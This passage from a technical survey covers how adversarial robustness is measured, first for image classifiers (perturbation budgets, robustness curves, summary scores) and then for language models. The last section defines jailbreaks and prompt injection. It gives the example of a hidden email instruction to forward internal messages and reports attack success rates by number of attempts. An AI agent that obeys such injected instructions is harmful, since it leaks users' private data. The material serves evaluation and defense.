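These differences in rank correspond to large differences in accuracy. C6 has 66.7% robust accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ budget but 7.8% at the standard ℓ1 budget of 12, while C8 has 35.7% and 51.7% respectively. Most, but not all, of the reordering comes from comparing models trained for different norms. Among the 12 models trained for ℓ∞, C6 is first under ℓ∞ and tenth under ℓ2. On ImageNet, where every model was trained for ℓ∞, the order depends much less on the norm, and the same three models are in the top four under all four norms.

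### Which budgets matter

When two curves cross, the choice between the models depends on which attack budgets matter. Small budgets matter most if an attack has to go unnoticed. Redgrave and Czajka showed each of 330 people 50 pictures of birds: ten original photographs and copies of each attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. For each picture, participants said whether someone had altered it. They mostly missed the smallest changes, but spotted more than half of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at small budgets are the greater danger, especially where a human operator could notice something wrong.

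The participants had seen examples of altered pictures and were looking for alterations, so people with no reason for suspicion would probably notice fewer. A visible change can also still fool a system that nobody is watching, such as an upload filter that processes millions of pictures. No single threshold fits every image, because, as Göpfert and colleagues note, whether people see a change depends on the image, which no norm can capture. They regard robustness to changes that are small under a norm as a reasonable lower bound on robustness to changes that people can't see.

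A budget is too large if it lets the attacker change what the picture shows. One way to look for this limit is to measure how far apart the classes are. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two sampled images of different classes was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. A budget of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for MNIST but not for traffic signs.

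A classifier must start to trade accuracy for robustness when the budget reaches half the distance between the closest two images with different labels. An attacker can then turn either image into the one halfway between them, and the classifier can give that image only one label. Some researchers put the limit at the full distance, which is too high. For traffic signs the limit is 0.035, or about 9/255, barely above the standard CIFAR-10 budget. For CIFAR-10 it is about 34/255. However, a single close pair forces an error on only one image, so robust accuracy could still be high somewhat beyond these limits.

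Distances between classes set a generous limit on attack strength, because a picture can stop looking like its label long before it matches a real picture from another class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this for their own CIFAR-10 model, which ranked first on RobustBench. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person got it right and was confident.

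By this rule, 727 of the images no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model. Without these 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of the full attacked test set correctly, and they predict that robust accuracy would level off at roughly the same figure as adversarial training is scaled further.

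The three raters' average accuracy on these images was 25% lower after the attack than before it, so the attack accounts for much of the difficulty, though some CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to recognize even before an attack. Three raters from one team are also a small sample. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that changes computed on a robust network fool people more easily than changes computed on an ordinary one. A budget that was small enough for the models of 2018 may therefore become too large as models improve.

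At such budgets, a model with higher measured robustness can be worse at classification. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the reverse of a normal attack, in which small changes to MNIST digits alter the true label while the model's answer stays the same. Forty people labelled the results, and the changes made under ℓ0 succeeded in 55% of cases. Models with higher ℓ0 robustness agreed with the human labels less often on these digits, because they had learned to ignore changes that alter the true label.

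A budget can also be too large to distinguish between models. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 3 on ImageNet, five of the ten models that Scionis and colleagues tested have between 1.0% and 4.8% robust accuracy, although their curves may differ considerably at smaller budgets. Liang and colleagues give a more extreme case, using a distance meant to imitate human perception. Earlier work had set the budget at 0.5, but much smaller changes succeeded on all 85 images they tested.

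For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the human studies support giving most weight to budgets up to 8/255 and treating leads beyond that with caution. They don't give a reason to favor 8/255 over 2/255 or 4/255. Which of these budgets should count most depends on whether people will see the images and how much clean accuracy the user can give up.

### The case for a fixed budget

Croce and colleagues fixed one budget per norm and dataset on RobustBench so that everyone who submits a model knows the threat model in advance and can train for it, and so that results are directly comparable across its more than a hundred models. They repeat Carlini's criticism that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, tested models under threat models they hadn't been trained for and used excessively large perturbations. A curve that extends far beyond the training budget, or into another norm, is open to the same objection if readers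 treat every part of it as a fair test.

Fixing a common budget in advance also limits cherry-picking. When two curves cross, researchers who choose their own budget can make either model look better. A common budget also lets outside researchers concentrate their testing on one attack strength. RobustBench invites them to attack the listed models with methods designed for those models and records any lower robust accuracy they find, work that few people would repeat at ten budgets.

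The computation required is a weaker argument against reporting a whole curve than it was in 2020. AutoAttack can take about 7,500 queries per image on a robust model, so running it at ten budgets can take about 75,000. The largest ensembles of Scionis and colleagues produce a whole curve with 12,000 queries.

The particular budgets are harder to defend. Croce and colleagues took them from earlier papers and say they are small enough to leave the true label unchanged. Liang and colleagues object that this reasoning would justify other values equally well, and they found no rigorous argument for the usual ones. The results of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change the true label of some images.

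Croce and colleagues warn that a good result in their ranking doesn't guarantee safety in real use, and that some of the listed models have other aims, such as being small or quick to train. One entry aims for robustness that adapts to each image rather than robustness at a single budget, so the ranking doesn't measure what that model's developers wanted. A fixed budget is useful because everybody reports results at the same point. A leaderboard would keep this benefit if it also published results at smaller budgets, and readers could then see whether a model's position depends on the budget chosen.

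### One network for a range of budgets

If the best network depends on the budget, a user who faces attacks of varying size might have to keep several. Hou and Liu propose a single network that takes the budget as a second input. A small added module turns ε into two lists of numbers, Γ(ε) and B(ε), and uses them to adjust the network's internal features F(x):

adjusted features = (1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε)

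During training, each attack uses a budget drawn at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0, and the network receives that budget as input. The module increases the parameter count by 4.6%. The table compares this network on CIFAR-10 with the best of the five specialized ResNet-18 networks at each budget.

| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
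| Best specialized network | 95.09% | 86.80% | 79.28% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| New network, input set to the true budget | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
| New network, input always 8/255 | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% |
| New network, input always 0 | 93.85% | 86.60% | 74.50% | 44.93% | 11.68% |

With the true budget as input, the new network beats the best specialized one everywhere except on clean images. But as Hou and Liu acknowledge, a defender doesn't normally know how large a change an attacker has made. The second row joins points from several classifiers, like a smoothing curve that takes the best noise level at each radius, so no classifier deployable against an unknown attacker has that curve. With the input fixed, the old trade-off returns, and the last two rows cross between 1/255 and 2/255.

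The row with the input fixed at 8/255 is the fairer result, and it is still an improvement. At all five budgets, its accuracy is two to four points higher than that of the network trained only at 8/255, so a user choosing between the two wouldn't need to know the budget. At 4/255 it even does better than the same network with the true budget as input.

The method works less well on harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the larger of the two network designs that Hou and Liu tested reached 21.82% at 8/255 when given the true budget as input. A network trained only at that budget reached 39.61%.

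## Reducing a curve to one number

Many models are hard to rank by comparing their curves, so researchers often summarize each curve as a single number. Every such summary weights some budgets more than others, so when two curves cross, the choice of summary can determine which model ranks higher. The table shows the usual summaries for models A and B from the ten-image example, with distances in units of 1/255.

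| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 30% | 0% |
| Mean distance | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Median distance | 2.5 | 6 |
| Average robust accuracy from 0 to 8/255 | 45% | 67.5% |
| The same, divided by clean accuracy | 50% | 75% |

### Mean and median distance

Carlini and colleagues list the mean or median size of the smallest adversarial perturbation as a common definition of robustness. If dᵢ is that size for input i, the mean over N inputs is (1/N) · Σᵢ dᵢ, and the median is the middle value when the sizes are sorted. Neither requires the evaluator to choose a perturbation budget.

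A few very robust images can dominate the mean. If model A's largest distance were 30 instead of 12, its mean would rise from 4.3 to 6.1 and overtake model B's, although its robust accuracy would be the same at every budget below 12. The mean is also infinite if the attack fails on even one image. Leaving such images out understates the model's robustness, and replacing their distances with a maximum value makes the result depend on that maximum.

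The median avoids both problems in most cases. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports it as the budget at which the model's accuracy is 50%. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), a contest between models and attacks, also scored models by the median. For each image, it used the smallest distance that any of the five best attacks found.

But the median gives only one point on the curve. Model A's three largest distances could be 4 or 400 without changing the median, and a model that misclassifies 49% of clean images can still have a large one. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that the median is infinite if attacks fail on more than half of the images. This would happen to the top RobustBench entry if an evaluator attacked it only up to 8/255, where it still classifies most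 images correctly.

### The area under the curve

As with the Attack Optimality Index, the area under the robust accuracy curve up to a limit E is the mean distance after any distance above E is reduced to E:

∫₀ᴱ R(ε) dε = (1/N) · Σᵢ min(dᵢ, E)

Each of the N images adds 1/N to the height of the curve at every budget below its distance dᵢ. It therefore adds dᵢ/N to the area under the curve up to the limit E, or E/N if dᵢ is greater than E. Dividing this area by E gives the average robust accuracy over budgets from 0 to E.

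With E = 8, model A's distances become 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 8, 8 and 8. Their mean is 3.6, or 45% of the limit. Model B has no distance above 8, so its mean stays at 5.4, or 67.5% of the limit. Model B scores higher because it leads at every budget from 1 up to 7, and the area gives those budgets the same weight as budgets just below 8, where model A leads by 30 points.

Medical statisticians use the same formula for survival times and call the result the restricted mean survival time. Royston and Parmar (2016) point out in *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* that if the survival curves of two treatments cross, the difference in area can change sign. They consider a test at a single time limit "too fragile" and compare the treatments at ten limits instead. *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* uses a single limit but fixes it in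 advance, so researchers cannot choose one that favours their treatment.

The limit matters just as much for classifiers. The next table gives the average robust accuracy of each of the five CIFAR-10 networks that Hou and Liu trained at different budgets. The averages are calculated from their results by linear interpolation between the tested budgets.

| Training budget | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
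|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 54.9% | 29.7% | 14.9% |
| 1/255 | 85.9% | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 77.9% | 61.5% |
| 4/255 | 83.7% | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| 8/255 | 80.1% | 75.4% | 64.9% |

The network trained at 1/255 ranks first at the smallest limit and fourth at the largest, while the one trained at 8/255 goes from fourth to first.

The trapezoid rule estimates the area by drawing straight lines between tested budgets, and a coarse grid distorts the area as it does the curve. Testing only at 0 and 8/255 would give models A and B averages of 60% and 45%, which reverses their order. The area also depends on the lowest budget tested. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) calculates it from 0.05 to 0.35, which leaves out clean accuracy and every budget below about 13/255. With a minimum-norm attack, the evaluator can average the capped distances directly, without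 a grid.

### Adjusting for clean accuracy

A model with higher clean accuracy starts higher on the curve, so it can have a larger area even if it loses accuracy faster. For this reason Cinà and colleagues consider the area an unfair comparison between models with different clean accuracy. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, divide by the starting value:

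adjusted area = (1 / (E · R(0))) · ∫₀ᴱ R(ε) dε

One way to reduce a robustness curve to one number is to average the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps across attack strengths. One study used this measure to compare networks trained on MNIST digits with networks trained on CIFAR-10, which reached about 99% and 80% clean accuracy. The digit networks kept a larger share in nearly every comparison up to a perturbation budget of 0.3. That finding is tentative because the only attack was FGSM, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 sometimes rose again at large budgets, which is a sign of a weak attack.

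Dividing by clean accuracy can rank a model first even if it is less accurate at every budget. Suppose one model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% to 54% as the budget grows, and another's falls from 60% to 45%. Their average accuracies are 72% and 52.5%, but their adjusted scores are 80% and 87.5%. Kunhardt and colleagues also warn against comparing tasks with different numbers of classes, since guessing is right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten. The adjustment suits a study of how quickly attacks reduce performance. Someone choosing a classifier should care about how much accuracy remains, and clean accuracy should count towards that. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robots, reports clean performance alongside its clean-normalized area.

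Another adjustment is to subtract a baseline, as in the Accuracy-Robustness Area from *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019). This is the area between a model's curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier, with no upper limit on the budget. If the curve falls in a straight line, the area is a triangle whose height is the clean accuracy minus the baseline and whose width is the budget at which the curve reaches the baseline. One CIFAR-10 network had 68.4% clean accuracy and fell to the 10% baseline at a budget of about 0.07, so the triangle's area is ½ · 0.07 · 0.584 = 0.0204, compared with a measured area of 0.0197.

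McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, argue that accuracy too low for practical use should not count towards a robustness score. They measure the area under the curve only up to the budget at which accuracy falls below a threshold τ. With τ = 50%, model A scores 2.1 and model B scores 5.0. Lowering τ to 25% raises model A's score to 3.9 but model B's only to 5.4. In their tests with τ = 70%, a network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 scored higher than networks trained at larger budgets. Training at larger budgets improved accuracy at attack strengths where it was already below the threshold. A threshold makes sense when an application requires a minimum accuracy, as with a mail sorter that saves money only if its error rate is below 5%. Otherwise, the score depends on an arbitrary cutoff.

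### Expected robustness: a real case

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, give the area a different interpretation. Their "expected robustness" is the average accuracy when the budget is drawn at random, with every value from 0 to a target equally likely:

expected robustness = (1/E) · ∫₀ᴱ R(ε) dε

Only the size of the attack is random. For each size, the attacker still looks for the most damaging change.

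They used it to compare two ways of adversarially fine-tuning ordinary pre-trained networks. The usual way is to attack the training images at the full target budget from the start. Their scheduled version uses no attack for the first 12 epochs, raises the budget steadily to the target by epoch 37, and holds it there until epoch 50. The table shows the results for a vision transformer (ViT) on photographs of 120 dog breeds, with a target of 4/255. The second and last rows are calculated from the others.

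| | Fixed budget | Scheduled budget |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.40% | 70.69% |
| Average accuracy at 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255 | 36.5% | 41.1% |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 19.97% | 15.69% |
| Expected robustness | 36.93% | 41.62% |
| Expected robustness divided by clean accuracy | 65.5% | 58.9% |

The trapezoid rule assigns a weight of one eighth each to clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 4/255, and one quarter to robust accuracy at each of the three budgets in between. Scheduling raised the score by 4.7 points. Clean accuracy directly contributed 1.8, the middle budgets contributed 3.4, and the drop in robust accuracy at 4/255 subtracted 0.5.

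The indirect effect of clean accuracy is larger. At the three middle budgets, the scheduled network lost an average of 29.6 points from its clean accuracy, while the other network lost 19.9. The scheduled network stayed ahead only because its clean accuracy was 14.3 points higher. Dividing by clean accuracy therefore reverses the ranking.

The scheduled network is less robust at 4/255, the budget both networks were trained for. But it is more accurate against smaller attacks on average, and much more accurate on clean images, so many users would reasonably prefer it. "Expected accuracy" would be a better name for the score, because a model's score can rise without the model becoming harder to attack.

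But higher clean accuracy doesn't guarantee higher expected robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned a robustly pre-trained ConvNeXt network on aircraft photographs, with a target of 8/255. Scheduling raised its clean accuracy from 74.7% to 78.0%, but robust accuracy fell from 48.0% to 36.5% and expected robustness from 62.22% to 57.07%. With ordinary pre-trained networks at 4/255, scheduling raised expected robustness in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, and robust accuracy at the target did not fall in 21 of them. The attack was APGD with only ten steps, so the robustness figures may be somewhat too high.

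### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues rank models by comparing each one with the best results in a pool. For every image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved:

d_def(x) = the maximum of d(x; f) over all models f in the pool

The curve drawn from these distances is the defense frontier. It describes an imaginary classifier that uses the best model for each image. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier, with both areas measured up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.

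If the distances of models A and B are listed in the same image order, the frontier's distances are 0, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12, with a mean of 6.4. Model A's index is 4.3/6.4, or 67%, and model B's is 84%. Adding a third model that misclassifies the first image and has a distance of 20 on the other nine raises the frontier's mean to 18 and lowers the indices of A and B to 24% and 30%, although neither model has changed. A high index means that a model is close to the best in its pool, but the whole pool may be weak.

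The pool affects two models' scores but not their order. No model in the pool can have a distance beyond the frontier's end point, so the limit never shortens a distance, and each model's area is its mean distance. The index divides every model's mean by the same number. Ranking by the index is therefore the same as ranking by mean distance, and just as sensitive to a few very robust images. Scionis and colleagues present the index as a way to avoid choosing a reference budget. It does avoid that choice, but it gives equal weight to every budget up to the frontier's end, including those far above the usual one.

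The choice of summary number affects the ImageNet ranking under ℓ∞. Model I3 has the highest robust accuracy at 4/255, with 54.1% compared to 51.3% for I4. But I3 ranks fourth by index, with only 75.0% compared to 79.5% for I4. I4 must have higher robust accuracy than I3 at some other budgets, and a user would need the curves to see whether those budgets matter.

Scionis and colleagues released a fixed reference pool to keep scores comparable. An index still can't be compared with one computed from a different pool or for a different norm.

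### Stated distributions and worst cases

All the averages over budgets are special cases of one formula, in which p(ε) is the weight given to each budget:

score = ∫ R(ε) · p(ε) dε

Weighting accuracy equally at all attack strengths up to E gives the average robust accuracy. Putting all the weight at zero gives clean accuracy, and putting it all at E gives robust accuracy at E. McCoppin et al. and Ngnawé et al. both allow for weights that match a particular application, and use equal weights only when no better weights are known.

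Stating the weights lets readers work out what a choice between models depends on. Suppose some of the dog photographs are attacked at 4/255 and the rest are clean. The scheduled network is 14.29 points more accurate than the fixed-budget network on the clean photographs and 4.28 points less accurate on the attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors overall unless more than 77% of the photographs are attacked. If 10% are attacked, the fixed-budget network is the better choice only when an error on an attacked photograph is more than about 30 times as harmful as an error on a clean one. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and the errors they cause aren't very harmful.

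Such weights need supporting evidence, and a distribution based on past attacks can change as soon as attackers learn which model is in use. An attacker who can use any budget up to E has no reason to pick one at random, because a larger budget never makes the attack less effective. Against that attacker, the relevant figure is robust accuracy at E, and high accuracy at smaller budgets doesn't compensate for low accuracy at E. By this measure, the fixed-budget network is better on the dog photographs, with 19.97% robust accuracy compared with 15.69%.

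Averaging over attack methods is harder to justify than averaging over budgets. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) combines several measures into a score from 0 to 100 and reports two versions, one averaged over all attack methods and one based on the most effective method for each attack objective. Adding an attack that rarely works can raise the averaged version, even though the model is no harder to break. The second version is never higher than the first and is safer to use.

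Even the full curve depends only on the distance to each image's nearest adversarial example, so neither the curve nor any summary of it shows how rare adversarial examples are. Olivier and Raj measure that rarity separately.

### When a summary is acceptable

If one model's curve is at least as high as another's at every budget, its mean distance, median distance and area can't be lower, provided both areas use the same limit, so summarizing the curves with any of these numbers won't reverse the ranking. Dividing by clean accuracy can reverse it, as with the model that falls from 90% to 54%.

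A summary is also useful for sorting many training runs, or when the user has good evidence about what attack sizes to expect. In either case, the evaluator should choose the norm, limit and weights before seeing the results and publish them with the score. Scionis and colleagues themselves caution that users can't tell from the area whether a model is stronger against small or large changes, and advise them to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose. If the curves cross within the range that matters, a report should give the budget at which they cross and each model's accuracy on either side of it.

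## Language models: attack success against attempts and computation

Large language models read and write text, so attackers change words instead of pixel values. Evaluators mostly measure two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the model is supposed to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in something the model will read while working for somebody else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the developer's own tests of that model, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. An AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer, might follow that instruction when its user only wanted a summary of the inbox.

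Pixel norms work because pixel values lie on a scale, and small moves along it rarely change what a picture shows. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the number that identifies each token is arbitrary, so token 501 isn't a slightly altered token 500. An evaluator can count changed tokens, much as ℓ0 counts changed pixels, but the count is a poor guide to meaning, because adding "not" reverses a sentence and rewording a whole paragraph can leave its meaning intact. Someone who writes a malicious email from scratch has no original text to measure changes against.

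### Effort in place of a pixel budget

When no norm limits the attack, the attacker may usually write anything that fits in the email or web page. Robust accuracy in the strict sense would then probably be close to zero for most models and useless for comparing them. Evaluators therefore limit the attacker's effort, and that limit is part of the threat model, like a query limit in a black-box attack on an image classifier.

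The simplest unit is the attempt, one complete try that the evaluator scores as a success or failure. A single attempt can take many queries if the attacker tests drafts on the model first. Tokens measure how much text those queries contain, which determines their cost. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens for Anthropic's newer model, so 200 trial runs of 10,000 tokens each would cost $16 in input. Computation is the natural unit for automated attacks because it can be compared with the computation the defender uses for training. Attacks by people can be measured in hours of expert work, which is how OpenAI counted its testing of GPT-5, according to the news site VentureBeat.

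These units don't convert neatly into one another. An attacker may spend a week preparing the text for one attempt, so a count of ten attempts means little unless the evaluator also describes the attacker.

### Benchmark scores in place of clean accuracy

Scores on ordinary benchmarks, such as coding or science questions, correspond roughly to clean accuracy, because they measure how well a model does when nobody is attacking it. But while clean accuracy sets an upper limit on robust accuracy, a benchmark score doesn't set one on resistance to attack, because coding questions and emails containing attacks are different tests.

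Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in June and July 2026, perform about equally well on ordinary work but differ more in their resistance to prompt injection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes Anthropic describing Opus 5 as comparable to Fable 5 on many evaluations and ahead on some. In Anthropic's September tests, 2.50% of attack attempts succeeded against Fable 5 when it operated a computer through the graphical interface, compared with 0.18% against Opus 5. In a web browser, the rates were 6.04% and 2.09%.

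This is weaker evidence than the comparison of matched image classifiers, some of which scored within 0.05 points of each other. "Comparable on many evaluations" is a loose description, and Fable 5 doesn't always answer the request itself. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's system can pass it to an older model, which is called a fallback. Some of the successful attacks may therefore have worked on the older model. Fallbacks also affect ordinary scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis received fallback answers on about 8% of its tasks and included them in Fable 5's score, and that another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one of which counted every refusal as a failure.

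### Success after k attempts

Suppose a test has N cases, and each attempt on case i succeeds with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The attack success rate after k attempts is the average chance that at least one of them succeeds:

ASR(k) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Two models can have the same 1% attack success rate on a single attempt but very different rates after repeated attempts. For example, one model might have pᵢ = 0.01 for every case, while attacks on the other always succeed on 1% of cases and never on the rest.

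| Attempts | Every case at 1% | 1% of cases always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1% |

These two models are the extremes. For a given average p, the success rate after k attempts is at least p and at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which it reaches only if all cases are equally vulnerable. The curve is flatter when the risk is more concentrated in a few weak cases. An evaluator who makes only one attempt per case can't tell the two models apart.

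Which model is safer depends on how the attacker distributes attempts. An attacker who sends one malicious email to each of 1,000 users should expect about ten successes against either model. If the attacker instead sends 100 emails to a single user, the chance of at least one success is 63% against the first model and 1% against the second, where the 1% is the chance that the user is one of the weak cases.

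Detection also matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to the attacker being caught and stopped with probability d. The chance of ever succeeding is then

p / (p + d − p·d)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, this is 17%, even if the attacker sets no limit on the number of attempts. A test that allows unlimited attempts without penalty represents an attacker who can practise in private.

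An evaluator who has run n attempts on a case and seen c successes can estimate the chance of at least one success in any smaller number of attempts, k, without more testing. The estimate is the chance that k of the n attempts, picked at random, include at least one success. This equals 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two successes in 200 attempts, the estimate for k = 100 is 75%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 63%, and on average it underestimates the true value.

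### What developers report

Anthropic has published attack success rates at several attempt counts for a series of models. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan for agents that use tools. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. Rival models had rates as high as 92%.

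The September 2026 tests use a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which grew out of the public competitions that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Participants wrote prompt injections against leading models, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that tended to work on more than one model. The 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its graphical interface. An attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Anthropic reports results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

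The last column of the table gives the ceiling 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, calculated from the one-attempt rate.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts tested | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% (100) | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | – | 78.6% (200) | 100% |
| Fable 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% (15) | 8.6% |
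| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% (15) | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% (15) | 1.5% |

The Opus 4.6 row shows the result VentureBeat reported without safeguards. With safeguards, attacks succeeded in 57.1% of cases within 200 attempts. The results without and with safeguards match 11 and eight cases out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests, so a single case probably changes the result by about seven percentage points. VentureBeat also reported a 0% success rate for 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, so results for one kind of task don't carry over to another. For Fable 5.1, the 1.0% at 15 attempts combines 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

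All the measured values are below their ceilings, as the formula implies when cases differ in vulnerability. The gap is clearest for Opus 4.5. If all its cases had been equally vulnerable, an attacker with 100 attempts would have succeeded in almost all of them, but the attacks failed in more than a third. The ceiling for Fable 5.1 is rough because a rate printed as 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%.

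Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1. It describes Opus 5.5 as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama models, and found that only Anthropic's gave results at several attempt counts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection test. OpenAI has since reported more detail. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate as about 0.05% on attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red and typed directly into the chat, and 3.77% on average on attacks hidden in content that an agent processed. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross,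 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of hidden ones.

A resistance of 97.13% is compatible with very different curves of attack success against attempts. If it is the rate for one attempt, success after ten independent attempts could be anywhere from 2.9% to 25%, and after 100 anywhere from 2.9% to 95%. OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by publishing a second point on the curve.

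### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

The Gray Swan benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks. A developer can easily test many models on it, but a model may resist known attacks and still fall to new ones, as Anthropic warns. Models that competition participants targeted also tend to do worse, because the participants tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic therefore leaves them out of its comparison.

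Attack success rates depend on the test set. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 at 15 attempts. In September the rate was 4.8%, but Anthropic had by then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and begun to include fallback answers, so the increase does not show that Opus 5 became easier to attack.

Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker, Shade, which learns from its successes and failures. It trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. A second version trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows results for models that reason before answering, without the extra safeguard against prompt injection. The success rate over all attempts corresponds to k = 1, and the number of scenarios with at least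 one success corresponds to k = 200.

| Model | First attacker, all attempts | First attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, all attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Both attackers had 200 attempts, but the second had more preparation, and its success rate against Opus 5 was 34 times as high. It also reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The number of scenarios in which the stronger attacker succeeds barely distinguishes the models, because it succeeds in nearly every scenario within 200 attempts, but its success rate over all attempts still ranges from 19% to 91%. On the fixed benchmark, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 in coding was only 0.3%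 after 15 attempts. The gap is large, but the scenarios differ, so a better attacker doesn't explain all of it.

Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the target so well. This is a fair reason not to treat 56.87% as a forecast, but a weaker reason to prefer the low figures, because the fixed attacks weren't written for these models at all.

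Fallbacks also complicate the reversal. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8, the older model, answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came from those answers. Attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the requests Opus 4.8 answered. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the cybersecurity classifier determined which requests it answered, and the most dangerous ones may not have reached it. The table ranks whole systems, so a change to the classifier could alter the ranking even if the models stayed the same.

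Different tests led to different verdicts on an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic reported that it had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Outside researchers at Simula emphasized the weaker results in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writing that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections.

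Attackers that learn during the test also violate the formula's assumption that attempts are independent. If each failure helps the attacker choose the next attempt, pᵢ rises with k, and the success rate can exceed the ceiling.

### Many attempts on few cases

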